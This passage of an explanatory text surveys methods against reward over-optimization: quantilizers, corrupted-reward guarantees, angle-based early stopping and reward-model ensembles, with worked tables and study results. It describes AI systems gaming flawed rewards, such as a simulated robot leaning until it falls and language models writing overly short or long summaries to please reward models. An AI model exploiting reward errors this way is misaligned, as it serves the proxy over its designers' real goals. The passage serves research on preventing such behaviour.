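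The limit applies to each action separately, which makes it stricter than a KL penalty. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed scores, a new model gave certain answers ten million times as often as the original did, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer using the top 1 percent could have given those answers at most 100 times as often as the original.

Best-of-n selection has a similar limit, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. But for a given limit, no method gets a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. If scores follow a standard bell curve, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1 percent averages 2.67, while the best of 100 averages 2.51.

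Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of the true objective. Let k be the average harm that the proxy fails to count when actions come from the base distribution, and let q be the share of actions that the quantilizer keeps. If the uncounted effects are never beneficial, the average true value is at least

(average proxy score of the kept actions) − k/q.

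The next table applies this to proxy scores that follow a standard bell curve, with k = 0.1.

| Actions kept | Average proxy score | Largest possible increase in uncounted harm | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | none | −0.10 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 2-fold | 0.60 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 5-fold | 0.90 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 10-fold | 0.75 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 100-fold | −7.33 |

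The guarantee is best at around the top 20 percent. Beyond that, each gain in the proxy score is small compared with the harm it could bring. The last column is a worst case, and the actual result will be better if harmful actions don't score especially well.

Designers need to know k to choose q, and they can't learn it from the proxy. Estimating a disaster rate of one in 100,000 directly would take records of at least several hundred thousand actions. If people instead cause a disaster in one of every 100 actions, a quantilizer using the top 1 percent might cause one every time.

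The guarantee also disappears if uncounted effects can be very good as well as very bad. A huge uncounted benefit from one action can then offset a huge uncounted harm from another, so a small average k no longer limits the harm. Carey proves that in this case only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds that doing somewhat better than a person must be enough for the task, and leaves open whether any important real task meets all the requirements.

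Long tasks are also a problem, because if an agent picks from the top 1 percent of actions at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of ten actions could become 100¹⁰ times as likely, which is no protection. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm. It assumes, roughly, that the harm from each decision can be counted separately, so it doesn't cover harm that comes only from the combination of decisions.

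In tests, quantilizers did better than full optimization but not always better than imitation. Carey used three simulated tasks with flawed rewards and recordings of people playing. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its reward for leaning forward, and a fully optimized agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers got better true results than the optimizer in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer using the top 1 percent did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. (The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's were neural networks trained on a few hundred games.)

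*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to false reward readings. Suppose a world has 10,000 places with readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 of them have false readings and a true reward of 0. An agent that seeks the highest reading may settle in one of those 100. An agent that picks at random among the 1,000 places with readings above 0.9 gets a true reward of at least 0.81 on average, even if all the false readings are in that group. The guarantee is weaker where an agent has to keep moving to earn rewards.

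### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule for stopping optimization before the true objective can fall. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which makes each policy a point in a space of behaviours. A reward function is a direction in that space, and the error in a proxy is the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true objective's. When the angle is zero, the two rank all policies the same way.

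Optimization first moves straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually it reaches a limit on what a policy can do. For example, a policy can't spend more than all of its time in one place. Optimization then has to move along the limit, at an angle to the proxy's direction.

Suppose the true objective is at most 30 degrees from the proxy. Movement within 60 degrees of the proxy is then within 90 degrees of the true objective, so it can't lower the true objective. At 60 degrees, the proxy score rises half as fast as it would if the movement followed the proxy exactly. The rule therefore stops the process when the gain in proxy score per unit of change in behaviour falls below half of its maximum. In general, if the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ, the cutoff is sin θ times the maximum, which is 17 percent for 10 degrees and 87 percent for 60. In Neth's example of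 happiness and beauty, the slowing of the proxy score near its limit looked harmless, but under this rule it is the signal to stop.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The rule prevented all of these declines, but stopping early gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. In the other four fifths or so of the experiments, there was no decline to prevent, so the rule could only lose reward. The rule therefore makes sense mainly where a decline would be intolerable.

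The guarantee requires an upper bound on the angle θ. Too high an estimate is safe but sacrifices more reward, and at 90 degrees optimization stops at the first limit it reaches. If the estimate is too low, the true objective may fall as far as it would have without the rule. The experimenters wrote both reward functions, so they could calculate the angle. Developers of a real system would have to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgements of the system's behaviour. Such an estimate can miss errors in situations the system hasn't yet reached, and a strong search may end up in those situations. In a large system, even measuring how often a policy takes each action takes a lot of work and gives imprecise results.

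For language models, Mahmoud and colleagues' sign of the peak is much easier to measure, but it is based on four training runs and comes with no guarantee.

### Scoring with several reward models

Quantilizers and early stopping leave the proxy unchanged. Developers can also change the proxy itself by lowering its score where its estimates are uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model may fit its data well and still be an unreliable target for optimization.

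In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. The table uses invented scores to show how each method would treat three answers. The first answer is good, the second is scored too high by one reward model, and the third is scored too high by all five.

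| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Fools all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

Simple averaging ranks the second answer above the good one. The two cautious methods avoid that mistake, but all three rank the third answer highest.

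Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters as the true objective and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. Best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates did not over-optimize with either cautious method, but it did with simple averaging. All three methods also produced better final answers than a single reward model, by up to about 75 percent. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

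Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining worked better than an ensemble of five made from the same pretrained model, and both worked better than a single reward model.

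Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because some errors were common to all members. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. Assistants overused stock answer formats.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Coste and colleagues' experiment, like Gao and colleagues', could miss errors that the gold model shared with its proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and examined the answers directly, where those errors were visible, so their result is the better guide to what an ensemble leaves unsolved.

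Ensembles also take a lot of compute, especially if each member needs its own pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one reward model with three separate output layers, which performed about as well as three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges several specialized parts into a single reward model. Both methods save compute by sharing more of the model, which probably makes the members' errors more alike.

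*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more reward models reduces reward hacking at a calculable rate, if the models are like random draws from possible training runs. But averaging cannot remove an error that every training run produces, however many models are used.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much extra judges are worth. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they reduce random error only as much as

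J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than 2.

Afrin and Shihab also show that, in a search over K candidates, the chosen answer falls short of the best one by at most 2√(2v log K) on average, where v measures the error left after averaging the judges' scores. This bound grows by about 41 percent when the search expands from a thousand candidates to a million. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from five judges to a hundred shrinks it by only about 8 percent. The bound assumes light-tailed errors, and it doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is better than an unoptimized one.

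Disagreement among the judges can't reveal the errors they share. If every judge rates flowery answers two points too high, the scores are the same as if flowery answers really were two points better. Only an outside measure of quality can tell these cases apart, but random noise in that measure looks like an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate judge outside the ensemble.
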